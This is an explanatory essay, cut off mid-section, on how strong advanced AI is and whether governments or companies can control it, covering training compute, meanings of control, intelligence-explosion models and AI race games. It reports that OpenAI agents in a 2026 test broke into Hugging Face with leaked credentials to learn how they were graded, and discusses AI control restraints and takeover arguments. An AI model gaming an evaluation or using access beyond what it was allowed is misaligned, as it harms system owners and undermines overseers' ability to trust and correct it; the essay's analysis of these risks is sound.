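# How strong is advanced AI, and can governments or companies control it?

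## The two questions in dispute and the terms they need

Public argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often treats two questions as one. The first is how strong the technology is and may become, that is, whether it is an ordinary invention with ordinary limits or something with dangerous reach. The second is whether governments or companies can control it. Neither question is new, but the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) reports that warnings from inside the AI industry in September 2026 revived the debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control.

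Events later that month showed that the choice of term settles little. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses humans in nearly every field, but the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI. As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. It therefore includes spam filters. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies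 to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and California's governor told his own agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

Two weeks before the order, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restated a very different view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They stood by the label they had given AI a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society at the pace at which people and organisations adapt, and that it is a tool rather than something like a new species. The word does not mean weak, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. The US government now applies "Super Intelligence" to spam filters, while two of the best-known critics of the idea of superintelligence put AI in a class with electricity. A reader could not work out from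 either name what a particular model can do, or who could stop it.

### From chips to a running model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Text goes in as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by numbers. The computer combines these numbers with the weights by multiplying and adding, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the chatbot's answer is complete.

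Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. The developer then feeds in text from websites, books and computer code, and at each point compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. A procedure called backpropagation calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and the computer adjusts all the weights accordingly. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough to be useful. Developers then adjust the weights in further rounds, called post-training, to favour helpful answers, correct solutions and refusals of harmful requests. They increasingly look for improvements in this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science by outside experts.

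Training is expensive because it takes so much compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* reports that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2025. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run tens of thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months.

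Running the finished model is much cheaper. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. Suppose a model has 10¹² weights. A budget of 10²⁶ operations then pays for training on about 17 trillion tokens, while an answer of a thousand tokens costs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, two seconds of arithmetic for the same chip. One training run uses as much computation as 50 billion such answers. (Real figures differ, because chips rarely reach full speed and many models use only part of their weights for each token.)

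Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. At one byte per weight, the model in this example takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in about a quarter of an hour. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and whoever has it needs only enough chips to run it, not the data, staff or machinery used to build it. Much of the dispute about control arises because a model is so much harder to build than to copy. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, turn away a customer or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, it can no longer do any of these things.

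Capabilities also spread without copying, because they get cheaper to reproduce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

A model by itself only returns text. An agent is a model run in a loop by software that acts on that text. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a command in a set format, the software carries it out, for instance by running a program or opening a web page, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next command, and the loop can continue for many steps with little human direction. A chatbot can become an agent without any change to its weights. Many copies can also work at once. During a test in 2026,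 hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test graded them.

As of December 2026, frontier models converse fluently in many languages, write and repair software, solve hard mathematical problems and, as agents, break into real computer systems. Progress has been fastest on tasks with easily checked answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. Expert reviewers, for example, rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their first trials. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underestimated how quickly models could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

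### Capability and power

Capability is what a model can do when someone tests it. Power is the ability to change the world against resistance, and it depends on access, resources and permission as well as capability. A model that can draft a flawless payment order cannot move money until someone connects it to a bank account. Social media recommendation algorithms are much less capable than a frontier model, but they have more influence over public life than most software because companies use them to choose which news billions of users see.

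In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor base their account of control on this distinction. They describe a chain in which rising capability leads to rising power, and rising power to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will keep rising indefinitely, which leaves two places to break the chain. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers or users intend, even once it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring that power. The two camps can therefore agree on what a test score measures and still expect different futures.

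The distinction is blurry because some capabilities let an agent gain access. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers without permission. For most work, an agent has to wait until a person or a company gives it access. Hacking is an exception, and probably the most important one at present.

### Four things that "control" can mean

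Control can mean limiting the development of AI, limiting access to it, governing its behaviour or limiting the harm it does. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing helps to distinguish these meanings. In it, a criminal has a model write a convincing email that tricks an employee into giving up a password.

Limiting development means preventing the model from being built, or delaying it. A government could pause training above a certain size, require a licence to build large models, or deny a rival country the chips. Then nobody, including the criminal, has such a model to use.

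Limiting access means restricting who may use an existing model or hold its weights. The developer can secure the weights and vet its customers, and a state can forbid open-weight releases. These measures stop a criminal only while no comparable model is available elsewhere. Export controls on chips are partly a limit on access and partly a limit on development, since the same chips train and run models.

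Governing behaviour means shaping what a model does once it is in use. Post-training can teach the model to refuse requests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect refusals to do little against phishing, however well the model is trained, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a thief. The thief's plans make the request criminal, and they are not part of the model's input. When a model runs as an agent, developers can also put restraints around it. They can grant the agent only the access its task requires, have a second model check each proposed action, cut the agent off automatically when its activity passes a threshold, or make its actions reversible. Researchers often reserve the phrase "AI control" for these outer restraints, while public debate uses "control" more broadly.

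Limiting harm means assuming that somebody will misuse the model and strengthening the defenses an attack would meet, without changing the AI itself. These defenses include mail filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening the orders that laboratories place for synthetic genetic material.

Policy writers call the two main strategies nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation tries to keep a dangerous capability in few hands by limiting development and access. Resilience aims to help society withstand harm from a capability that many people have. The strategies depend on different institutions. Only a state can stop a determined company from training a model, and the company that holds the weights has the most control over how the model behaves. Mail providers, hospitals and small public agencies that don't build models must do much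 of the work of limiting harm. Someone who calls AI "controllable" may mean any of these forms of control, and seldom specifies which.

### Four positions

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the most urgent disagreements about AI policy to a single question, whether AI is normal. The word "normal" combines two questions, how strong AI is and how well anyone can control it. A technology's strength does not determine how well it can be controlled. Nuclear weapons are about as strong as technologies get, yet states have had some success in limiting their spread because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Junk email is a much weaker technology, but nobody has managed to abolish it.

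Answers to the two questions therefore combine in four ways. US Senator Bernie Sanders treats AI as strong and controllable. In early December 2026, Giella reports, he called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence in order to "control this exploding and dangerous technology". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, represents the view that AI is strong and uncontrollable, because he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Sinha treats AI as limited and governable. He describes a language model as a text-prediction engine with no concept of truth, and thinks lawmakers can regulate such systems effectively once they drop the humanlike metaphors. Social media feeds are a clear example of AI that is limited but hard to govern. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes this difficulty to slow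 regulators and to how hard it is to prove that a feed caused a particular harm.

The labels make Sanders and Wang look further apart than they are. Wang is pessimistic about governing a superintelligence that already exists, and about letting AI improve itself without constraint. But he also urges leaders not to hand society over to AI, which only makes sense if he thinks they have a choice. Sanders wants to act earlier, by limiting development, so he could agree entirely with Wang about superintelligence itself.

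Thompson's views split in a similar way. He accepts that AI's effects on jobs have so far been slow, but still thinks its risks may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why accepting the first view does not commit someone to a position on the second. They base their case for slow economic change on diffusion, the spread of a technology through organisations after its invention. Their argument about misuse instead depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and an attacker does not have to wait for a company to reorganise its workflows.

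Narayanan and Kapoor's position is also mixed. In 2025 they held that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, but that nonproliferation was infeasible because the know-how is already widespread, costs keep falling, and a well-funded state can easily afford to train its own model. They now write that controlling agents is not a solved problem and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, though they remain cautiously optimistic that enough investment would let control keep pace. Their view of nonproliferation has not changed. In their reply to Thompson, they write that it could delay the spread of models by a few months at most.

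People who agree about AI's strength can also want opposite things. Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take bottlenecks (slow steps that limit the speed of a whole process) seriously. Their chart groups the chief executives who promise a century of progress in a few years with some of the industry's harshest critics, because both expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The executives want to reach superintelligence sooner, while the critics want to slow its development.

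### Why the evidence conflicts

Five kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Theoretical arguments can address systems that nobody has built, but they are only as good as their premises. One premise is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of that loop two to ten years away. On that assumption, most arguments based on AI's present limits become weak. Comparisons with earlier technologies draw on actual events, but their conclusions depend on whether AI resembles electricity or the atom bomb in the relevant respect.

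Tests measure models directly, under conditions the testers choose. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the US bar exam. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that this result reveals little about legal practice, because the exam rewards memorisation. Incident reports cover events outside the laboratory, but selectively. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. The record of laws, export controls and company safeguards shows what institutions have managed with the models they have faced so far.

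These kinds of evidence can support different conclusions without any of them being wrong. An exam score concerns what a model can do today. Employment figures reflect how firms have so far used models that are often a year or more old, and a theoretical argument may concern a model that does not yet exist. An incident depends on the agents' capability, the access they had and the care their owner took, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how two groups interpreted the break-in at Hugging Face differently. AI safety researchers looked at what the agents had tried to do and mostly saw a failure of alignment, which they expect to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while security professionals looked at what OpenAI had left open to the agents and mostly saw a company that had skipped basic precautions.

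## Theoretical arguments about how strong AI can become

Theories about how strong AI can become differ mainly over what will limit it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important limits come from the firms, laws and habits that have to adapt to AI, and from the time it takes to test things on people. Their opponents argue that AI could take over AI research and accelerate it. Both arguments concern systems well beyond those in use, so evidence from current models can support either one without settling which is right.

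### Four stages and their speed limits

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor start from a standard account of how innovations spread. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation means building products with them. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the final stage. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

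Each stage has its own limits on speed. Invention slows down when researchers concentrate on popular ideas. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the examples of neural networks, which the field sidelined for decades, and the transformer, a single design that has dominated for most of the past ten years despite its familiar weaknesses. It also cites a study of more than a billion citations, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas are less likely to gain influence in fields that publish more papers.

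Innovation is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also held by its employees and not written down, so a model cannot learn it by reading.

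Adoption depends on how fast people change their habits, and diffusion on how fast organisations and legislatures reorganise. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses air traffic control to show how long diffusion can take. It still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the costs of delay are enormous.

Faster invention does not shorten the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore expect transformative economic effects to take decades without predicting a slowdown in capabilities. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they wrote that the new converts might have misunderstood it. They said that one weak release did not support the thesis, just as a breakthrough the next day would not undermine it. The thesis is therefore consistent, but hard to refute with results from inside a laboratory.

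### Limits outside the system

The next step in the argument is that benefits and harms arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, so people have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. The 2025 restatement adds that an AI system cannot remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the system. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

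Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of these limits are "(and should be)" external. The human body responds to a drug at its own pace however good the AI is, but a government in a hurry could waive a trial, and a company can give an AI agent its passwords. Part of the forecast therefore depends on people choosing to keep the limits in place, which is why they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. They do not want to keep every delay, though. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues asked how regulators could speed up drug testing, and wrote that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform.

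### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the usual idea of superintelligence doesn't make sense. They object to popular charts that place animals, humans and future machines on one line of rising intelligence, because nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank species on a single scale and because power matters more. People today can alter the climate because of their knowledge and tools, since their biology hardly differs from that of their distant ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another tool, so they think a future AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than those people.

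Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions such as chess, where a player who teams up with a program can hardly do better than defer to it, because the program's speed is decisive. But they think few important tasks resemble chess. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and stay in charge of the whole. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

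In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The incoherence objection works against definitions that need a single scale, but not all do. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". This definition needs no single scale because it compares machines and people activity by activity. *The Power of Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily great cognitive ability or computing resources that still obeys the laws of physics, and asks whether its power would be unbounded. Both definitions are coherent, but neither settles how much such a machine could do.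 The impossibility objection is more interesting because it depends on how many tasks turn out to be like chess.

The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting. He argues that evolution on the African savanna did not select for success in forecasting contests, so there is no particular reason to think humans have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he is using a biological notion of human ability, which they reject. They think the limit comes from chance in the events themselves, and that better polls and training can shift it but help people as well as machines. They also think forecasting needs little computation, so a trained team with simple software can extract nearly all the useful information from the data.

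This reply answers the point about the savanna, but it depends on people continuing to contribute something to the team. If an AI could forecast as well alone as with a human partner, the partner, like the chess player, would have the authority to decide but no skill to add.

### AI that does AI research

Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The modern version of the argument requires only that AI become good at AI research, not that one machine surpass everybody at everything.

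*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a feedback loop in AI research. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. The paper concentrates on software because an improved model can be put to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models match experts at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

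Older technologies also had feedback loops. For example, better chips run better chip-design software. But human engineers still did much of the work in each round, while AI could take over a growing share of it. Thompson contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60 percent chance that AI will cross the threshold of self-improvement by 2028.

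### The returns to research effort

A loop of this kind can still fizzle out because ideas get harder to find. Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number called r. In the simplest model, each doubling of the total research done so far yields r doublings of software efficiency, which is the amount of useful work a given stock of chips can do.

If the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, the research workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, because more efficient software runs more AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce is 2^r times as large, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

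Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If r is 0.8, the second takes nearly 14 months and the tenth about three and a half years. If r is 1.2, the second takes about ten and a half months and the tenth less than three and a half months. The doublings then shorten so quickly that the mathematical model reaches infinity in less than eight years. No physical process can do that, so the acceleration can last only until r falls or some other limit takes over.

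More detailed models calculate r as λ divided by β. λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers join in, given that they partly duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets λ to 0.4 and β to 0.32 by default, which makes r 1.25. With these values, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by about 32 percent, while each doubling of software efficiency slows it by about 20 percent for a workforce of a given size. Under full automation, doubling software efficiency also doubles the workforce, so progress ends up only about 6 percent faster after each doubling. An r above 1 implies explosive growth, but with these values it would start slowly.

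Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Most central estimates of r since then are somewhat above 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues cite, found values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

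The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the conclusion. Ho and Whitfill's own essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reports that the plausible values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, and that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews an earlier study and likewise finds the evidence inconclusive. The historical data also come largely from years in which humans did the research with a growing supply of chips, whereas the model requires an estimate of what happens when AI does the research with a fixed supply.

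### The work that AI cannot do

Full automation is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that AI can do a share p of the research work, at s times the human speed, and people do the rest at their old pace. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work automated (p) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
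| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 9 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If half the work of research still needs people, even infinitely fast AI only doubles its pace. Once AI is fast, its speed matters less than how much work is left for humans. When AI does 90 percent of the work, raising its speed from 100 times the human rate to infinity adds little, while automating another nine percentage points multiplies the speed-up by more than five. Research can never go more than ten times as fast if people must still do a tenth of the work, but that limit keeps rising if each generation of models shrinks the human share. Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is about whether that share stays fixed.

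In a 2026 note on Anthropic's figures about the automation of its own research, Narayanan argues that AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects humans to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since AI already writes nearly all the code for many teams. These teams ship software moderately faster, he writes, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. This is reasonable evidence about a single step in automation, but weaker evidence about a long series of steps, because developers can also try to automate the work between tasks.

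In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) assumes that the human share of research work shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. An intelligence explosion is still possible in this model if two conditions hold. AI must take over new kinds of research tasks fast enough, or the remaining human work slows research down. It must also become more efficient at the tasks it already does, or a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Rapid progress on one condition cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

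Tadepalli's model also raises the ceiling. The simple formula assumes that one research task can't substitute for another, so no amount of extra coding makes up for a missing decision about what to try. Tadepalli allows some substitution between tasks, measured by a number σ, and finds that the ceiling on research capacity is (1 − p) raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). With σ at 0, this gives the limit in the right-hand column of the table. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling at 90 percent automation is about 370 times what the human researchers could do alone, instead of 10 times. People who agree on how much of the work AI can do could therefore still disagree enormously about the result if they assume different values of σ.

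Tadepalli estimates a return for each condition, and both returns have to exceed 1 for an explosion. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for capability, meaning the share of tasks that AI can do, is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. This result depends most on the rate at which efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

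The 49 percent figure also leaves out some obstacles. Tadepalli counts the chips needed to run AI researchers, but not those needed to train models or run experiments. Chan and colleagues note that, according to the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more, which slows each round of self-improvement however clever the researchers are. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a sudden takeoff.

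Narayanan and Kapoor have come to take the argument about recursive self-improvement more seriously. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, and that external limits would prevent it from leading to superintelligence anyway. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it was achieved. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement arrives. By November, the first question on Kapoor and colleagues' research agenda was how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will.

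### Attackers, defenders and second chances

Thompson has doubts about safety because AI tends to develop dangerous abilities that even its makers did not foresee. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption of AI need not delay attackers, but argue that governments can shift the advantage to defenders by investing in resilience.

That answer is sound but incomplete, because their own premise that institutions adopt technology slowly also applies to defence, which often depends on those institutions. A criminal can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears, while a hospital has to approve, test and install the fix. The slowness that protects workers from sudden displacement therefore also leaves defenders behind. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in cybersecurity, where both are largely digital. They are more worried about biology,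 because a virus spreads by itself but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", and Nate Soares object that there may be no second chance. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but in their view, developers can test safety methods only on AI that is too weak to overpower humanity. The first AI strong enough to do so would be the first real test, and if the methods failed then, nobody would be left to correct them.

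Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI gains power gradually as people deploy it, rather than in a single leap, so failures show up early, while they do little harm. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so companies have to fix it before they can give it more to do. This is a good answer if progress is gradual and power comes only through deployment, but it is weaker if r is well above 1, because a company could then go through several generations of models internally before customers or regulators saw any of them. Narayanan accepts part of this in his note, where he writes that people stay in control if they are involved at enough points in the research, but could lose control under "full RSI", a closed loop without them.

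### Premises that evidence could settle

Several of these premises can be tested. Chan and colleagues say researchers could estimate r better if companies reported how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Controlled experiments could show whether results from small training runs hold for large ones, and so whether the supply of chips would limit automated researchers.

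The amount of work that still depends on people is harder to measure, because most tests use tasks with easily checked answers and this work probably consists of other tasks. Kapoor and colleagues ran trials of open-ended research in which expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' first papers, and they plan to repeat the trials as models improve. Narayanan's argument that humans will remain a bottleneck will weaken if the agents' papers begin to pass, and strengthen if the papers keep failing while the agents' scores on checkable tasks keep rising.

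Researchers can test the claim about human ability by checking the predictions on forecasting and persuasion, provided the tests compare AI working alone with trained people who have good tools. External limits take longer to check, since the evidence is how many years pass between a capability and its effects. No test can settle whether superintelligence is coherent, because that depends on the definition. A direct test of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would be the disaster itself, so researchers can only approach it indirectly, by checking whether safeguards developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

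## Theoretical arguments about who could control AI

A limit on AI works only if somebody imposes it in time and rivals respect it. Most theories of control are about what could prevent either of these. A few are instead about the danger that someone gains control of advanced AI and becomes too powerful to restrain.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and their customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

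Cars are a good example. When Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to exhaust fumes in the 1950s, drivers already had millions of cars and the industry had strong reasons to resist regulation. Regulators eventually made cars cleaner. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, draws on such cases to argue that the dilemma is real but not hopeless, because knowledge and control vary separately. In civil aviation, nobody can calculate every way a complex system might fail. But strong control makes up for this weak knowledge, because a limited number of competent organisations fly standard aircraft with several layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules.

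The same article lists AI among the hard cases, which it calls weakly defined technologies. One name covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at the name will catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas is similarly sceptical of banning AI techniques, because most techniques have both good and bad uses or don't correspond to any identifiable harm. He would regulate capabilities instead.

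AI fits both descriptions, depending on the stage. Training a frontier model looks like aviation, since only a few companies can do it and they need enormous data centres. Using models is much more widespread. But even for training, AI lacks the broad agreement on strict control that aviation has.

### Which half of the dilemma applies now

*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) puts AI in the late half. It argues that people already use AI so widely that nobody can practically withdraw it, and that strict regulation now would mostly shut down good uses, such as scientific research, without eliminating malicious ones. This fairly describes today's chatbots and open-weight models, but it has little bearing on models that nobody has trained yet.

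In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could stop governments from restraining future AI models if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. He lists 15 developments and rates how reversible each one is. He rates social dependence on AI, the kind of obstacle Collingridge had in mind, as difficult to reverse. He rates only five developments as "almost impossible" to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient ways of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of models that can run and copy themselves without human help.

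All five involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Society became dependent on cars over decades, but a company can lose control of a model as soon as it publishes the weights, before anyone knows what the model can do. Collingridge's two stages can therefore overlap, and governments may lose the ability to change a model's effects before they know what those effects are.

Both halves apply today, but to different models. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments may recognise one only after passing it.

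Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people can reverse and correct, instead of trying to predict better. Following the same logic, Barnett recommends that governments track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing and open talks between the United States and China. None of these would halt AI development by itself. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should start building expertise and institutions now, because that takes years. The case is strong for measures that cost little and are easy to undo. It is weaker for Barnett's proposal to require chips that refuse to work unless they report their location, because a government that acquires such a tool may be reluctant to give it up.

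### Racing to the precipice

Even a developer who knows the risks may ignore them to stay ahead of a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winning team's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

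A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, for enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. When e is 0, they don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they think a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the cut also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the one race out of n that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), and no team then wants to change its choice. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

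When µ is 2, meaning the range of skill is twice as wide as the range of precautions, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

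More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more enmity between them. Less obviously, knowing rivals' skill can also increase the danger. When every team can see the others' skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity. If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. It would have chosen a higher safety level if it had not known its rival was so close.

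Having more teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is about 0.5 percent with five teams and 1.3 percent with two.

Nobody has measured µ or e for AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this, arguing that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to sell. If they are right, a careful company could win the race. But customers reward a company only for preventing failures they can see, so the argument applies much better to everyday errors than to rare catastrophes.

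### Two firms and a penalty

A simpler game shows why companies might race even if they would all prefer to stop. Two firms each decide whether to pause or race. In each cell of this table, the first number is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

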